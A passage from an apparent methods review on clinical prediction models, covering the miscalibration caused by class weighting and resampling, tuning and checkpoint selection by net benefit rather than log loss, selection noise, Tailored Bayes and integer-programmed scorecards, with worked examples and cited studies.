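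The method also has practical advantages. The log loss of a logistic regression is convex, so two teams with the same data normally get the same coefficients whatever starting values their software uses. Smooth net benefit is not convex, and is almost flat for patients far from the threshold. Gorgels and colleagues therefore started from a model already fitted by log loss, and made the approximation steeper in stages. Log loss also uses information from every patient, so data from men far from the threshold for a prostate biopsy help estimate the effect of age for those near it.

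### Why weighting adds little to a flexible model

Many developers try to build the costs into log loss by giving patients with the disease a larger weight, a. For a patient with true risk p, the expected loss becomes

−a p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Setting the slope with respect to q to zero gives the best prediction:

q/(1 − q) = a × p/(1 − p)

The weight multiplies the odds by a. With a weight of 9, the predictions change as follows:

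| True risk | Prediction with weight 9 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 16% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 40% | 86% |

A cut-off of 50% on the weighted model selects the same patients as a cut-off of 10% on the unweighted one. In general, a weight of (1 − t)/t moves the threshold from t to 50%. With the weighted model, however, a woman whose risk is 5% would hear that it is 32%. In a logistic regression of the correct form, a weight of 9 only adds ln 9 (about 2.2) to the constant, and dividing the predicted odds by 9 undoes it.

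Resampling has much the same effect. Random oversampling duplicates patients with the rarer outcome, random undersampling discards patients with the more common outcome, and SMOTE creates artificial patients by interpolating between similar real ones. If 4% of patients have the disease, balancing the groups multiplies the odds of disease by 96/4 = 24. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* derives the relation between the true and resampled probabilities, and a correction that reverses the change.

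Choosing a weight for the likelihood also chooses a threshold. If the weight balances the two groups, a cut-off of 50% is equivalent to treating everyone whose risk is above the prevalence, regardless of the treatment's benefits and harms. *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025) nevertheless recommends weighting, on the grounds that 50% is then often a suitable threshold and researchers need not estimate one. In the paper's example, which sorts drug compounds into three classes, weighting left accuracy at 0.70 and raised balanced accuracy, the average share classified correctly in each class, only from 0.65 to 0.66.

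### Class weighting and resampling in clinical data

Resampling is popular. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) found 3,097 publications proposing a variant of SMOTE or a related method. If the algebra is right, resampling should damage a model's calibration but hardly change its ranking of patients.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, looked for that damage in ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. They retrained published models, in some cases with the help of the original developers, and changed only the balance of outcomes in the training data. The calibration intercept should be zero, and a negative value means that the predicted risks are too high. If balancing only multiplies the odds, the intercept should fall by the logarithm of the multiplier. For six of the models, this is very nearly what happened after random undersampling:

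| Outcome and model | Patients or records with outcome | Expected intercept | Observed intercept | AUROC, before and after | Brier score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | 0.83, 0.83 | 0.027, 0.184 |
| Death in intensive care, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | 0.89, 0.88 | 0.034, 0.155 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | 0.76, 0.75 | 0.089, 0.212 |
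| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | 0.83, 0.82 | 0.098, 0.183 |
| Raised ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −1.38 | 0.76, 0.74 | 0.144, 0.216 |
| Diabetes in Pima women, logistic regression | 34.9% | −0.62 | −0.63 | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.158, 0.168 |

Across all datasets and models, AUROC typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01, while the Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080. AUROC clearly improved only for predicting low blood glucose in intensive care, where undersampling raised it from 0.88 to 0.91 but also raised the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

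The formula does not fit every case. For low blood glucose in type 1 diabetes, the intercept fell by less than half the expected amount. In the intensive care mortality model, oversampling moved the intercept only to −0.91, perhaps because boosted trees can isolate duplicated patients without changing the predictions for others. Two of the models already had intercepts near −3 before any resampling, so we can learn little from them about the effect of resampling. Andersen and colleagues did not test whether recalibration would correct the miscalibration.

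Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, tested this in 18 simulated scenarios with 2,000 datasets each. They trained six algorithms with no resampling and with four kinds of resampling. When 20% or 2% of patients had the outcome, resampled models nearly always overestimated risk. Adjusting the intercept removed most of the difference in Brier scores, but it rarely made resampled models better calibrated than models trained without resampling. They did not adjust the slope, so a fuller recalibration might have done more. Resampling did improve the ranking of patients for support vector machines and, to a lesser extent, random forests, but the gains were small. For logistic regression, Van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, had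 already found no gain in AUROC and strong overestimation of risk.

Individual clinical models show the same pattern. *Enhancing sarcopenia screening in primary care*, which concerns the loss of muscle in older people, compares three weights at a cut-off of 50%:

| Weight on patients with sarcopenia | Equivalent threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 81.2% | 88.6% |
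| 4.5 | 18% | 86.5% | 85.1% |
| 9 | 10% | 89.4% | 81.3% |

The AUROC was 0.91 without weighting and 0.92 with a weight of 4.5, so weighting mainly lowered the threshold. *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay* reports that a model of delays in reaching hospital after a stroke had a Brier score of 0.180 with SMOTE and 0.122 without it. Recalibrating the SMOTE model lowered its score to 0.123, which is no better than the score without SMOTE.

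### Statin decisions for 5.8 million patients

In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested more drastic changes to the training loss than weighting. Their aim was fairness, in the sense of a model that works well for women and men and for each racial and ethnic group. They used American insurance records of 3,253,609 women and 2,549,256 men aged 40 to 75 who had no history of cardiovascular disease or statin use. The models predicted the ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from coronary heart disease. The estimated incidence ranged from 8.3% among Asian patients to 13.6% among Black patients.

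The baseline was a single model trained on everyone with log loss. The researchers compared it with separate models for each group and with two kinds of altered training loss. One added a penalty for differences between groups in log loss or AUROC. The other focused training on whichever group currently had the worst result. In a further experiment, the penalty pushed the model towards equalised odds, which means the same sensitivity and specificity in every group.

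Pfohl and colleagues judged the models by net benefit at 7.5% and 20%, the thresholds in American guidelines. They adapted the metric because a statin prevents only some events. Statins lower LDL cholesterol by about 43%, and each reduction of 1 mmol/L lowers the risk by 22%. With an average LDL of 3.01 mmol/L, the relative reduction in risk is 1 − 0.78^(3.01 × 0.43), or 27.5%.

None of the alternatives consistently had a higher net benefit than the baseline. Some did slightly better in certain groups, but only because they were better calibrated near the threshold. Once the researchers adjusted each model's cut-off for miscalibration, no alternative beat the baseline in any group. The baseline needed this adjustment too, since it modestly overestimated risk.

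A strong penalty for unequal odds pushed all predictions towards the average risk, making them too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones. This reduced net benefit. Changing the cut-offs recovered most of the loss, but sensitivity and specificity then differed between groups again. Because the groups had different levels of risk, a calibrated model with one threshold was bound to have different error rates across them.

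This is good evidence for recalibrating before changing the training loss, but it has limits. About 82% of patients left the database or started a statin before their ten-year outcome was known, so the researchers gave more weight to the others to compensate. They also estimated the recalibration curves on the test patients, which slightly overstates how well recalibration works. Most importantly, none of the altered losses was net benefit, so the experiment cannot rule out that training on net benefit itself would help. Gorgels and colleagues later tested this directly.

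Later research has mostly focused on fairness. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes comparing net benefit between groups and trying to raise the lowest value. This need not reduce overall net benefit, because developers can use whichever model works best in each group. But raising the lowest value conflicts with maximising overall net benefit when treatment places are limited. The clinic must then treat only patients well above the ideal threshold, and lowering the threshold for one group takes places from another.

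### When the model is wrong near the threshold

The guarantee for log loss requires a model that can represent the true risks, and real models often cannot. Return to the groups with risks of 4%, 15% and 60%, and suppose that the developer needs a very simple rule that divides patients only once. There are two ways to do it without reversing the order of risk:

| Division | Predicted risks | Log loss | Treated at 10% | Net benefit at 10% |
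|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and middle / high | 8.1%, 60% | 0.360 | High | 0.111 |
| Low / middle and high | 4%, 33% | 0.401 | Middle and high | 0.128 |

The first division has the lower log loss, but patients do better with the second. Recalibration can't help, because the predictions of both rules already match the observed frequencies exactly. A different cut-off can't help either, because with the first rule the doctor can only treat the high group, everyone or no one, and treating everyone gives 0.094. More data would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. Even if the patients with the disease are weighted by 9, the first division still has the lower loss. Log loss averages over all thresholds, and across most of them separating the patients at 60% from the rest matters more than separating 15% from 4%.

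The same can happen with logistic regression. Gorgels and colleagues describe a predictor whose effect on the log-odds is weak at low values and strong at high ones. A straight line fitted by log loss has a slope between the two and may be wrong near the threshold. In their example, the fitted line gains 0.036 in net benefit, compared with 0.063 for the best possible line.

A more flexible model removes this problem but needs more data. With few patients, the developer has to limit the number of splits or penalise large coefficients, which makes the model less flexible again. The developer usually chooses those limits by average log loss too, so the model can miss a detail that matters only near the threshold, even if it could have represented that detail without the limits.

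Errors in the predicted risks can also make t the wrong cut-off. Suppose t is 5% and a patient's predicted risk is 4%. If the prediction could be wrong by 10 percentage points, the true risk is between 0 and 14%. Treatment would gain at most 0.09/0.95 = 0.095 true positives and lose at most 0.05/0.95 = 0.053, so a cautious doctor would treat. If the error is at most two points, the possible loss is larger than the possible gain, and the doctor would not treat. Rothblum and Yona derive the cut-off that minimises the worst-case loss for a given amount of miscalibration. Using data on patients with traumatic brain injury, they found realistic cases in which this cut-off led to better decisions than t. The developer still fits the model in the same way, but has to estimate how wrong it might be.

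Supporters of likelihood can reply that a rigid model should be made more flexible, by replacing the straight line with a curve or adding a second split to the rule. In the three-group example, a second split would raise net benefit from 0.111 to the full 0.128 and preserve the good predictions at other thresholds. This works if there are enough patients to estimate the extra risks and doctors do not need a rule simple enough to remember. Otherwise, the developer should compare the two divisions by net benefit before choosing one.

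## The case for tuning and stopping by a clinical metric

In the three-group example, using net benefit to compare the two divisions affects only which one is chosen. The predicted risks within each division still come from minimising log loss. Some researchers take the same approach to clinical models in general, fitting with a smooth loss but choosing hyperparameters and checkpoints by a metric that reflects the clinical task.

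Delahunt and colleagues argue for tuning and stopping by a clinical metric. They point out that most guidance on clinical metrics covers the evaluation of a finished model, after developers have made the choices that shaped it. They know of only one earlier clinical model whose developers tuned it this way, a blood test for infection and sepsis. They deliberately leave the training loss unchanged. In microscopy, for example, it can be easier for a network to learn to recognise a parasite than an "infected patient", and the software can then display the parasites for a doctor to check.

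### How the search works

The developer repeats a simple loop:

1. Pick a setting, such as a tree depth of 3 and a penalty of 1.
2. Fit the model to the training patients by minimising log loss.
3. Predict the risks of the validation patients.
4. Compute the clinical metric, such as net benefit at a threshold of 10%, from these predictions and the outcomes.
5. Keep the model if it is the best so far, and return to step 1.

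To choose a checkpoint, the developer needs only one training run and carries out steps 3 to 5 after each epoch. Only step 2 requires a gradient.

The developer also needs a way to pick the next setting. A grid search tries every combination on a list, and a random search draws settings at random. Delahunt and colleagues used the tree of Parzen estimators, which takes earlier results into account. After some random trials, the software ranks the settings by the metric and splits them into a good group, such as the best quarter, and the rest. It then looks for a setting that is common in the good group and rare in the other. Suppose four of the five best trials used trees with three or four levels, but only three of the other 15 did. Those depths are four times as common among the good trials (80% against 20%), so the next trial will probably use one of them. This calculation uses only the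 order of the results, so it works even if the metric has no slope.

Choosing settings by a clinical metric may raise log loss only slightly, because many settings have nearly the same loss. In simulations with neural networks that predict survival, *Evaluation of machine-learning models to measure individualized treatment effects* (2025) reports 200 trials of this method per dataset. The best 60% of settings typically had a validation loss within 5–8% of the lowest, so the loss hardly separates them. The worst 10% had a loss about 35–50% above the lowest, which is enough to rule them out.

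The decision threshold should not be part of the tuning. Washton and Toma (2026), in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, trained a model of opioid misuse on the assumption that a missed case is three times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio implies a threshold of 25%. They then tried every threshold from 5% to 95%, in steps of one percentage point, on validation patients and kept the one with the highest F1. They fixed it before testing, so the test was fair, but the search replaced their three-to-one ratio with the one implicit in F1.

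### Tuning by patient instead of by video

The first experiment of Delahunt and colleagues concerns *Loa loa*, a parasitic worm. During mass drug treatment in affected regions, health workers test people for the worm and withhold the drug from those with heavy infections. For the test, software looks for moving worms in a video of fresh blood in a capillary. If the blood has coagulated, the worms cannot move and the software may miss a dangerous infection, so the researchers needed a second model to detect coagulation.

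Each patient had seven videos, and the researchers took one still frame from each video. A support vector machine scored every frame, and the score of the Nth video became the patient's score, where N was a hyperparameter. The researchers ran the hyperparameter search twice with the same type of model, once to maximise the AUROC over videos and once to maximise the AUROC over patients.

The search by patient gave a much better ROC curve for patients, while the curves for videos were very similar. The two AUROCs were uncorrelated across the settings tried, so working well for videos did not make a setting more likely to work well for patients. The hinge loss, which is the support vector machine's training loss, gave results similar to the video-level AUROC.

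Both searches used the AUROC, so the result compares tuning by video with tuning by patient and doesn't show whether net benefit would be a better guide than log loss. Part of the gap also arises because N affects only the patient's score. The video-level AUROC is the same for every N, so a search guided by it can pick a good N only by luck. Tuning the classifier by video and then choosing N by patient might have closed some of the gap.

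### When to keep a checkpoint

The second experiment used the network that recognises twin pregnancies. The ultrasound recordings came from Zambia and the United States, and the aim was to detect twins in places without trained sonographers. The project required a specificity of at least 90%. After each of the 40 epochs, numbered 0 to 39, the researchers computed five metrics on the validation patients:

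| Metric | Best epoch |
|---|---|
| Log loss, weighted to balance the two groups | 22 |
| AUROC | About 20, then flat |
| Sensitivity at 90% specificity | 29, then mostly level |
| Fisher distance | 35 |
| Partial AUROC, specificity above 90% | 39 |

The Fisher distance is the gap between the two groups' mean scores, divided by the sum of their standard deviations. The partial AUROC covers the range of specificity acceptable for the project, although such a range does not correspond to a fixed risk threshold.

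By the usual convention, the developers would have kept epoch 22, but plots of the scores show twin and single pregnancies further apart at epochs 29 to 39. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) explains why log loss can get worse while separation improves. Log loss is the sum of calibration error, which recalibration can remove, and refinement error, which remains after perfect recalibration. The two often reach their lowest points at different epochs. Once a network separates the training patients almost perfectly, more extreme predictions lower its training loss further, but these predictions are overconfident on new patients. For example, if the predicted probability of twins falls from 10% to 2% for a patient carrying twins, the log loss for that patient rises from 2.3 to 3.9, even if the model separates the other patients better.

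Something like this happened with the twin network at epoch 35, when it gave very low scores to twins before about 80 days of pregnancy but separated the other pregnancies more cleanly. Delahunt and colleagues accept missing the early cases because they are hard to recognise at any epoch. But a doctor might take a very low score as reassurance that there is only one baby, so anyone who uses this checkpoint should restrict it to later pregnancies.

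The evidence for the later epochs is weaker than it looks, because the researchers judged the checkpoints on the same validation patients they would use to choose them. The checkpoint with the highest sensitivity in those patients can't score lower there than epoch 22, so this comparison was bound to favour the clinical metric. The results for *Loa loa* also come only from validation patients. The steady rise over many epochs is better evidence than the height of the peak. Delahunt and colleagues show one of five folds and report that the others behaved similarly, which makes a chance trend less likely. To measure the gain for new patients, they would have needed a third group.

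### Choosing a checkpoint and stopping the training

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, did use separate test data, though mostly not clinical data. They trained networks on 26 tabular datasets and two image collections, then measured how far each chosen checkpoint fell short of the best one on the test data. The target metric was accuracy, F1 averaged over the classes, or a correlation coefficient between predicted and true classes. When they trained to the end and then chose a checkpoint, the target metric was often as good a guide as a validation loss, or better. When they also used the metric to decide when to stop training, the results were sometimes worse than with a validation loss.

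In the second procedure, training stopped once the metric had gone 20 epochs without improving, with ties not counted as improvements. This rule probably works badly for metrics that change in steps. The smallest datasets had about 1,000 cases, about 135 of them for validation, so accuracy could change only in steps of 0.7 percentage points. It could easily stay level for 20 epochs while the model was still improving.

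Stopping by validation loss can also end training too soon. In the twin study, a rule of stopping after ten epochs without improvement would have ended training at epoch 32, before the checkpoints from epochs 35 and 39 were produced. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) compares early stopping with a fixed 300 epochs on METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset. The fixed schedule generally gave better calibration, discrimination and clinical utility, although one network ranked patients slightly better with early stopping. These results come from only one dataset. Saving every checkpoint and choosing afterwards avoids the problem, though it takes some extra computing time.

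### Fifteen tuning metrics in Dutch primary care

Vereijken, Reps and colleagues (2026), in *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models*, tested the choice of tuning metric on a much larger scale. They used records from Dutch general practices for three tasks:

| Outcome | Patients | With the outcome | With the outcome in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
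| Dementia within five years | 30,000 | 1,029 (3%) | 257 |
| Lung cancer within three years | 173,373 | 1,065 (0.6%) | 266 |
| Colorectal cancer within one year of anaemia | 87,570 | 1,280 (1.5%) | 320 |

For each task, they tuned four algorithms (a decision tree, AdaBoost and two kinds of gradient boosting) by each of 15 metrics, which gave 180 models in all. They chose the settings by grid search with threefold cross-validation on 75% of the patients and tested the models on the other 25%.

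On average over patients, the models were often similar. Decision trees tuned by any of five metrics, including log loss, the Brier score and the AUROC, had an AUROC of about 0.76 and similar calibration. Log loss worked well for one kind of gradient boosting and the Brier score for the other. AdaBoost depended more on the choice of metric. Tuning it by AUROC, average precision (a way of calculating the AUPRC) or sensitivity gave the best discrimination but the worst calibration. The other metrics gave good calibration, but discrimination was at least 10% worse.

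Tuning by AUROC often did not produce the model with the highest AUROC on the test patients. With about 260 cases in the test set, an AUROC of 0.76 has a standard error of nearly 0.02, so chance can easily reorder models that are almost equally good. The same thing happened with XGBoost in a smaller study, *In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke*, where the cross-validated AUROC was 0.873 when tuning by F1 and 0.868 when tuning by AUROC. For random forests the order was reversed, at 0.862 and 0.868. If both searches had tried the same settings on the same division of patients, tuning by AUROC could not have given a lower cross-validated AUROC. The gaps therefore probably reflect differences between the searches more than any advantage of F1.

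Predictions for individual patients varied more than the averages suggest. One patient's predicted risk of colorectal cancer ranged from 1.5% to 51% among gradient boosting models that differed only in the tuning metric. Vereijken and colleagues also compared each model's classifications with those of the model tuned by AUROC, and in most cases the two models agreed on more than 70% of patients. In the lung cancer task, 70% agreement would still mean that the two models classified about 13,000 of 43,342 patients differently.

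These figures show that the choice of metric can matter for a patient, but they don't isolate the metric's effect. The range from 1.5% to 51% is an extreme case among nearly 22,000 test patients. The researchers also did not measure how much the risks would change if they kept the same metric but divided the patients differently. That variation can be large. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, stress that the penalty strength is an uncertain estimate, especially in small datasets.

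Vereijken and colleagues also set the classification threshold at each model's average predicted risk rather than at a clinical threshold. It therefore varied between models, whereas a doctor would apply the same threshold to all of them. Their 15 metrics did not include net benefit. The study is a good reason to check how stable individual predictions are, but it can't show whether tuning by net benefit leads to better decisions.

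### How noisy a clinical metric is

Suppose that 50 of the validation patients have the disease. Measured sensitivity can then change only in steps of two percentage points. If the true sensitivity is 80%, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.057, or nearly six points, so an estimate anywhere between 69% and 91% would not be surprising. To reduce the standard error to two points, the developer would need 400 patients with the disease, or 8,000 validation patients in total at a prevalence of 5%. Sensitivity at a fixed specificity is even noisier, because the developer also has to estimate the cut-off from the healthy patients.

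Comparing checkpoints on the same patients reduces the standard error of the difference between them. Suppose one checkpoint finds 40 of the 50 and another finds 42, a difference of four points. With two separate groups of 50 patients, the standard error would be 7.7 points. With the same patients, the error comes only from those on whom the checkpoints disagree. If the second checkpoint finds four patients that the first misses but misses two that the first finds, the standard error is 4.9 points. If it finds the same 40 and two more, the standard error is 2.8 points. Even then, the difference is less than one and a half standard errors.

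The noise in net benefit also comes from the patients whom two models classify differently. In the three-group example, the two divisions classify only the middle group differently. This group makes up 30% of patients and has a true risk of 15%. At a threshold of 10%, treating it raises net benefit by 0.017. The standard error of that difference is about 0.022 with 100 validation patients and 0.007 with 1,000. Selecting by net benefit would therefore choose the better division about three times in four with 100 patients, and about 99 times in 100 with 1,000. Selecting by log loss would usually choose the worse division with 100 patients, and almost always with 1,000.

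The two metrics disagree strongly in that example, but they often agree about which real candidate models are good, and noise then matters more. Skalak, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2007), in *Classifier Loss Under Metric Uncertainty*, trained about 2,000 models on each of 11 problems, two of them medical, and recalibrated them all. They then chose a model by one metric and judged it by another on separate test data. When they had only 100 or 200 cases for the choice, choosing by log loss gave the best results on each of nine metrics, better even than choosing by the metric used for judging. With 1,000 cases, most of this advantage was gone, and choosing by F1 gave the best F1.

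The nine metrics did not include net benefit, but they did include accuracy, which ranks models in the same order as net benefit at a threshold of 50%. The AUROC was a better guide to accuracy than accuracy itself at every sample size tested. A metric that uses the order of all patients is less noisy than one that counts only those who cross a threshold. A developer who wants high net benefit but has only a few dozen cases may therefore do better to choose a model by log loss.

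### The best of many candidates

Noise also inflates the winner's score when a developer compares many candidates, because the winner is chosen partly by luck. Suppose 40 checkpoints each have a true sensitivity of 80% and are tested on 50 patients with the disease. If their errors were independent, the best checkpoint would appear to have a sensitivity of about 92%, on average. In practice, checkpoints from one training run make many of the same errors. If the correlation between their errors were 0.9, the best checkpoint's apparent sensitivity would average about 84%.

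If the checkpoints are equally good, this optimism makes the reported figure wrong but doesn't harm patients. Patients are harmed when a candidate that scored well by luck is chosen over a better one. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this happens by re-analysing the searches from seven published studies. For example, if the first setting has a true error rate of 20%, and the search reaches one with 16% but then settles on one with 17% because its validation score is better, the search has lost a quarter of its gain.

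Among searches that improved noticeably on the first setting, about 60% lost nothing and 70% lost less than a tenth of the gain. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the first setting tried. In the subset that Schneider and colleagues examined most closely, with 500 to 5,000 cases per dataset, searches using log loss were slightly more likely than those using accuracy to lose some of the gain, but when they did, they lost less than half as much. Net benefit is likely to behave more like accuracy, since both depend on who is above a threshold.

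The number of candidates is often larger than it seems. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) points out that a developer who tries several ways of preparing the data and keeps the best one is also tuning.

### Nested validation, smoothing and a check on log loss

Nested validation removes the optimism from the reported result but doesn't improve the choice of model. The developer sets aside a fifth of the patients, runs the entire search by cross-validation on the rest, and tests the chosen model on the patients set aside. Repeating this for each fifth shows how well the whole procedure works on patients who weren't used to choose the model.

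*An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a study of thyroid cancer, is a thorough example. The researchers used five inner and five outer folds and repeated the process 100 times, which takes 2,500 fits for each setting. They then chose among six algorithms using the outer results, which makes those results slightly optimistic again, but they also kept a separate group of patients untouched until the model was final. The random forest and XGBoost had almost the same AUROC (0.944 and 0.945), and the researchers chose the random forest because it had the lowest Brier score.

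Reducing noise makes the choice itself more reliable. In the data Schneider and colleagues examined, compared with using a single validation set, repeating fivefold cross-validation five times reduced both the odds of a loss and its size by almost 40%. Dunias, Van Calster and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of hyperparameter tuning procedures for clinical prediction models*, found no clear benefit from repeating cross-validation, but they tuned by log loss, with at most two hyperparameters and mostly simple models. Repetition probably helps more with a noisy clinical metric and a flexible model.

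When choosing a checkpoint, the developer can average the metric over neighbouring epochs. Suppose sensitivity is 78%, 80%, 88%, 80% and 78% at epochs 27 to 31, and 84%, 84%, 86%, 84% and 84% at epochs 33 to 37. The highest value is at epoch 29, but the five-epoch average is 80.8% there and 84.4% at epoch 35, so epoch 35 is the safer choice. Averaging reduces only the noise that changes from one epoch to the next. If the validation patients are unusually easy to diagnose, every checkpoint will still look too good.

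Another common precaution is to pick the simplest model whose score is within one standard error of the best. Dunias and colleagues warn against this rule for clinical models. In their simulations, it often caused severe miscalibration because it favours strong penalties, which pull predicted risks towards the average.

Log loss can be used to check calibration, which does not affect the AUROC and affects net benefit only near the threshold. The check works best after recalibration, since otherwise a model may be rejected only because it is overconfident. Berta and colleagues propose recalibrating the model after every epoch by multiplying all log-odds by one factor, then choosing the epoch with the lowest recalibrated log loss. A factor of 0.5 turns a predicted risk of 90% into 75% and one of 10% into 25%. On most datasets with at least 10,000 cases, this method gave a lower final log loss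 than the usual one, and it often improved accuracy and AUROC too. Results on small datasets were less clear.

A developer can combine the two metrics by discarding every candidate whose recalibrated log loss is well above the lowest and choosing among the rest by net benefit. The margin has to be wide enough to keep the candidates with high net benefit. In the three-group example, the division with the higher net benefit has a log loss 11% above the other's, so a 5% margin would exclude it. A wide margin is reasonable with thousands of validation patients, because net benefit is then a reliable guide. With 50 cases, a wide margin mostly increases the risk of choosing a candidate whose net benefit is high by chance.

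## The case for building clinical utility into the fitting

Choosing among candidate models by net benefit works only if at least one of them makes good decisions, and there may be none if all were fitted by minimising log loss. A logistic regression with given predictors normally has one set of coefficients with the lowest log loss, and changing the penalty mostly shrinks them. If the best dividing line for decisions at a 10% risk threshold runs in a different direction from the one these coefficients give, tuning the penalty will not produce it.

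Vickers, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis*, therefore propose using net benefit earlier, as the quantity the software optimises. They consider it plausible that optimising the usual training loss does not optimise net benefit in at least some machine learning problems. They hypothesise that training on net benefit will sometimes produce a more useful model than training on mean squared error or another loss that ignores the consequences of errors. They mention some preliminary evidence and call for research into when this happens.

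The three-group example already shows that this modest claim can be true, since the rule with the lower log loss also had the lower net benefit. It is harder to say how often this happens with real patients, or whether software can find the better rule without making the model worse in other ways. Researchers have tried changing the weights in log loss, searching for good decisions without using a gradient, and smoothing net benefit so that it has one.

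### Giving more weight to patients near the threshold

Tailored Bayes, the method of Karapanagiotis and colleagues, keeps log loss but makes patients near the threshold count for more. The developer first needs a rough risk for each patient, either from an ordinary logistic regression or from an existing model. Each patient then gets a weight:

weight = exp(−λ × (rough risk − t)²)

A second logistic regression uses these weights in its log loss. If λ is 0, every weight is 1 and the method is ordinary logistic regression. With a threshold of 10% and λ = 10, a patient with an estimated risk of 10% has a weight of 1, one at 20% has 0.90, one at 40% has 0.41 and one at 60% has 0.08. The developer chooses λ by cross-validation. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient instead of a single value.

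These weights work differently from the class weights discussed earlier, which depend on the outcome and multiply everyone's odds. Here, two patients with the same predictor values get the same weight even if one is ill and the other is healthy. For a patient with true risk p and predicted risk q, the expected loss is

weight × (−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q))

The expected loss is still lowest at q = p, whatever the weight. Given enough data, a model flexible enough to represent every true risk would therefore make the same predictions under any weighting. The weights matter when the model cannot predict every risk accurately, because they determine where accuracy takes priority.

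The three-group example shows the effect. With λ = 10, and the true risks as the rough risks, the weights are 0.96 for the low group, 0.98 for the middle group and 0.08 for the high group:

| Division | Log loss | Weighted log loss | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and middle / high | 0.360 | 0.230 | 0.111 |
| Low / middle and high | 0.401 | 0.224 | 0.128 |

The weighted loss is lower for the better division, but it gives the high group so little influence that the model predicts a risk of 17% for the middle and high groups together, when 33% of them have the disease. The decisions at the 10% threshold are right, but the developer would have to recalibrate the model before anyone quoted its risks to patients.

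Karapanagiotis and colleagues used simulations to show when Tailored Bayes helps. In one simulation, two predictors lie between 0 and 1, and the true risk is x₂/(x₁ + x₂). The risk is above a threshold t when x₂/x₁ is greater than t/(1 − t), so the line that separates the patients to treat from the rest is x₂ = x₁ at a threshold of 50% and x₂ = 0.43x₁ at 30%. The slope of this line depends on the threshold, but changing the threshold in a logistic regression shifts the line without changing its slope. The ordinary model's line had roughly the right slope for 50% and the same slope at 30%, while Tailored Bayes adjusted the slope and brought the line close to its best position.

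In another simulation, between 5% and 30% of patients were wrongly recorded as healthy, and all of them had high values of both predictors. Most were far from the lower thresholds, so Tailored Bayes gave them little weight. With up to 15% of labels wrong, it stayed close to the best possible net benefit at thresholds below 50%, and it generally deteriorated more slowly than the ordinary model.

A more flexible model might do the same job as Tailored Bayes. The researchers compared Tailored Bayes with a flexible model made of many decision trees, on simulated data where the best dividing lines were curved. Tailored Bayes did as well or better when 10% or 30% of patients had the outcome, so a flexible model is not always better with limited data. But in that simulation, adding the square of each predictor would have given ordinary logistic regression exactly the right form, and a developer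 who plotted the data might have found this simpler solution.

### Tailored Bayes in breast cancer and heart surgery

The first clinical test concerned death within ten years of a breast cancer diagnosis. The training data came from 4,718 patients in the east of England, and the test data from 3,810 others. Doctors at a Cambridge hospital discuss chemotherapy if it would raise ten-year survival by at least 3 percentage points, and recommend it above 5 points. If chemotherapy lowers the risk of death by 22%, these figures correspond to thresholds for the ten-year risk of death of 0.03/0.22 = 14% and 0.05/0.22 = 23%.

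Tailored Bayes had a higher net benefit than ordinary Bayesian logistic regression at most thresholds. The largest gain was 3.6 true positives per 1,000 patients, at a threshold of 15%. At that threshold, this is equivalent to sparing about 20 in every 1,000 patients unnecessary chemotherapy. The number of affected lymph nodes had a stronger effect in the tailored model, so the method changed the relative importance of the predictors as well as the overall level of risk.

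The gain is small. The best result from a range of thresholds, 3.6, corresponds to about 14 true positives among the test patients. The researchers averaged over five splits of the training data but used the same test patients each time, so the average does not show how much the gain would vary in new patients.

The second test concerned 9,031 British patients who needed a new aortic valve. Surgeons can open the chest or insert the valve through a blood vessel, which is less risky for frail patients but causes more complications. One guideline recommends the second procedure if the predicted risk of death from surgery is above 10%, and another if it is above 20%. The rough risks came from a recalibrated version of EuroSCORE, the model surgeons already use. At 10%, Tailored Bayes had a higher net benefit than both EuroSCORE and the ordinary Bayesian model. At 20%, it did better than EuroSCORE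 but not better than the ordinary model.

The coefficients also depended on the threshold. An emergency operation had a larger effect on predicted risk in the model for 10% than in the ordinary model, and a smaller effect in the model for 20%. A hospital that used both thresholds would therefore need two models, which could give the same patient different risks. The plausible ranges for the coefficients were generally wider than in the ordinary model, as expected when many patients have little weight.

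### Searching for the best scorecard

Tailored Bayes still minimises a form of log loss. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, maximise net benefit itself, using integer programming. Their model is a scorecard, which gives whole-number points for each predictor and adds them up. Each decision threshold pᵢ has its own cut-off on the total score. The software chooses the points and the cut-offs that maximise

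sum over thresholds of (ωᵢ × net benefit at pᵢ) − C₀ × number of predictors used

Here ωᵢ is the weight of each threshold, and C₀ is a penalty that keeps the scorecard short.

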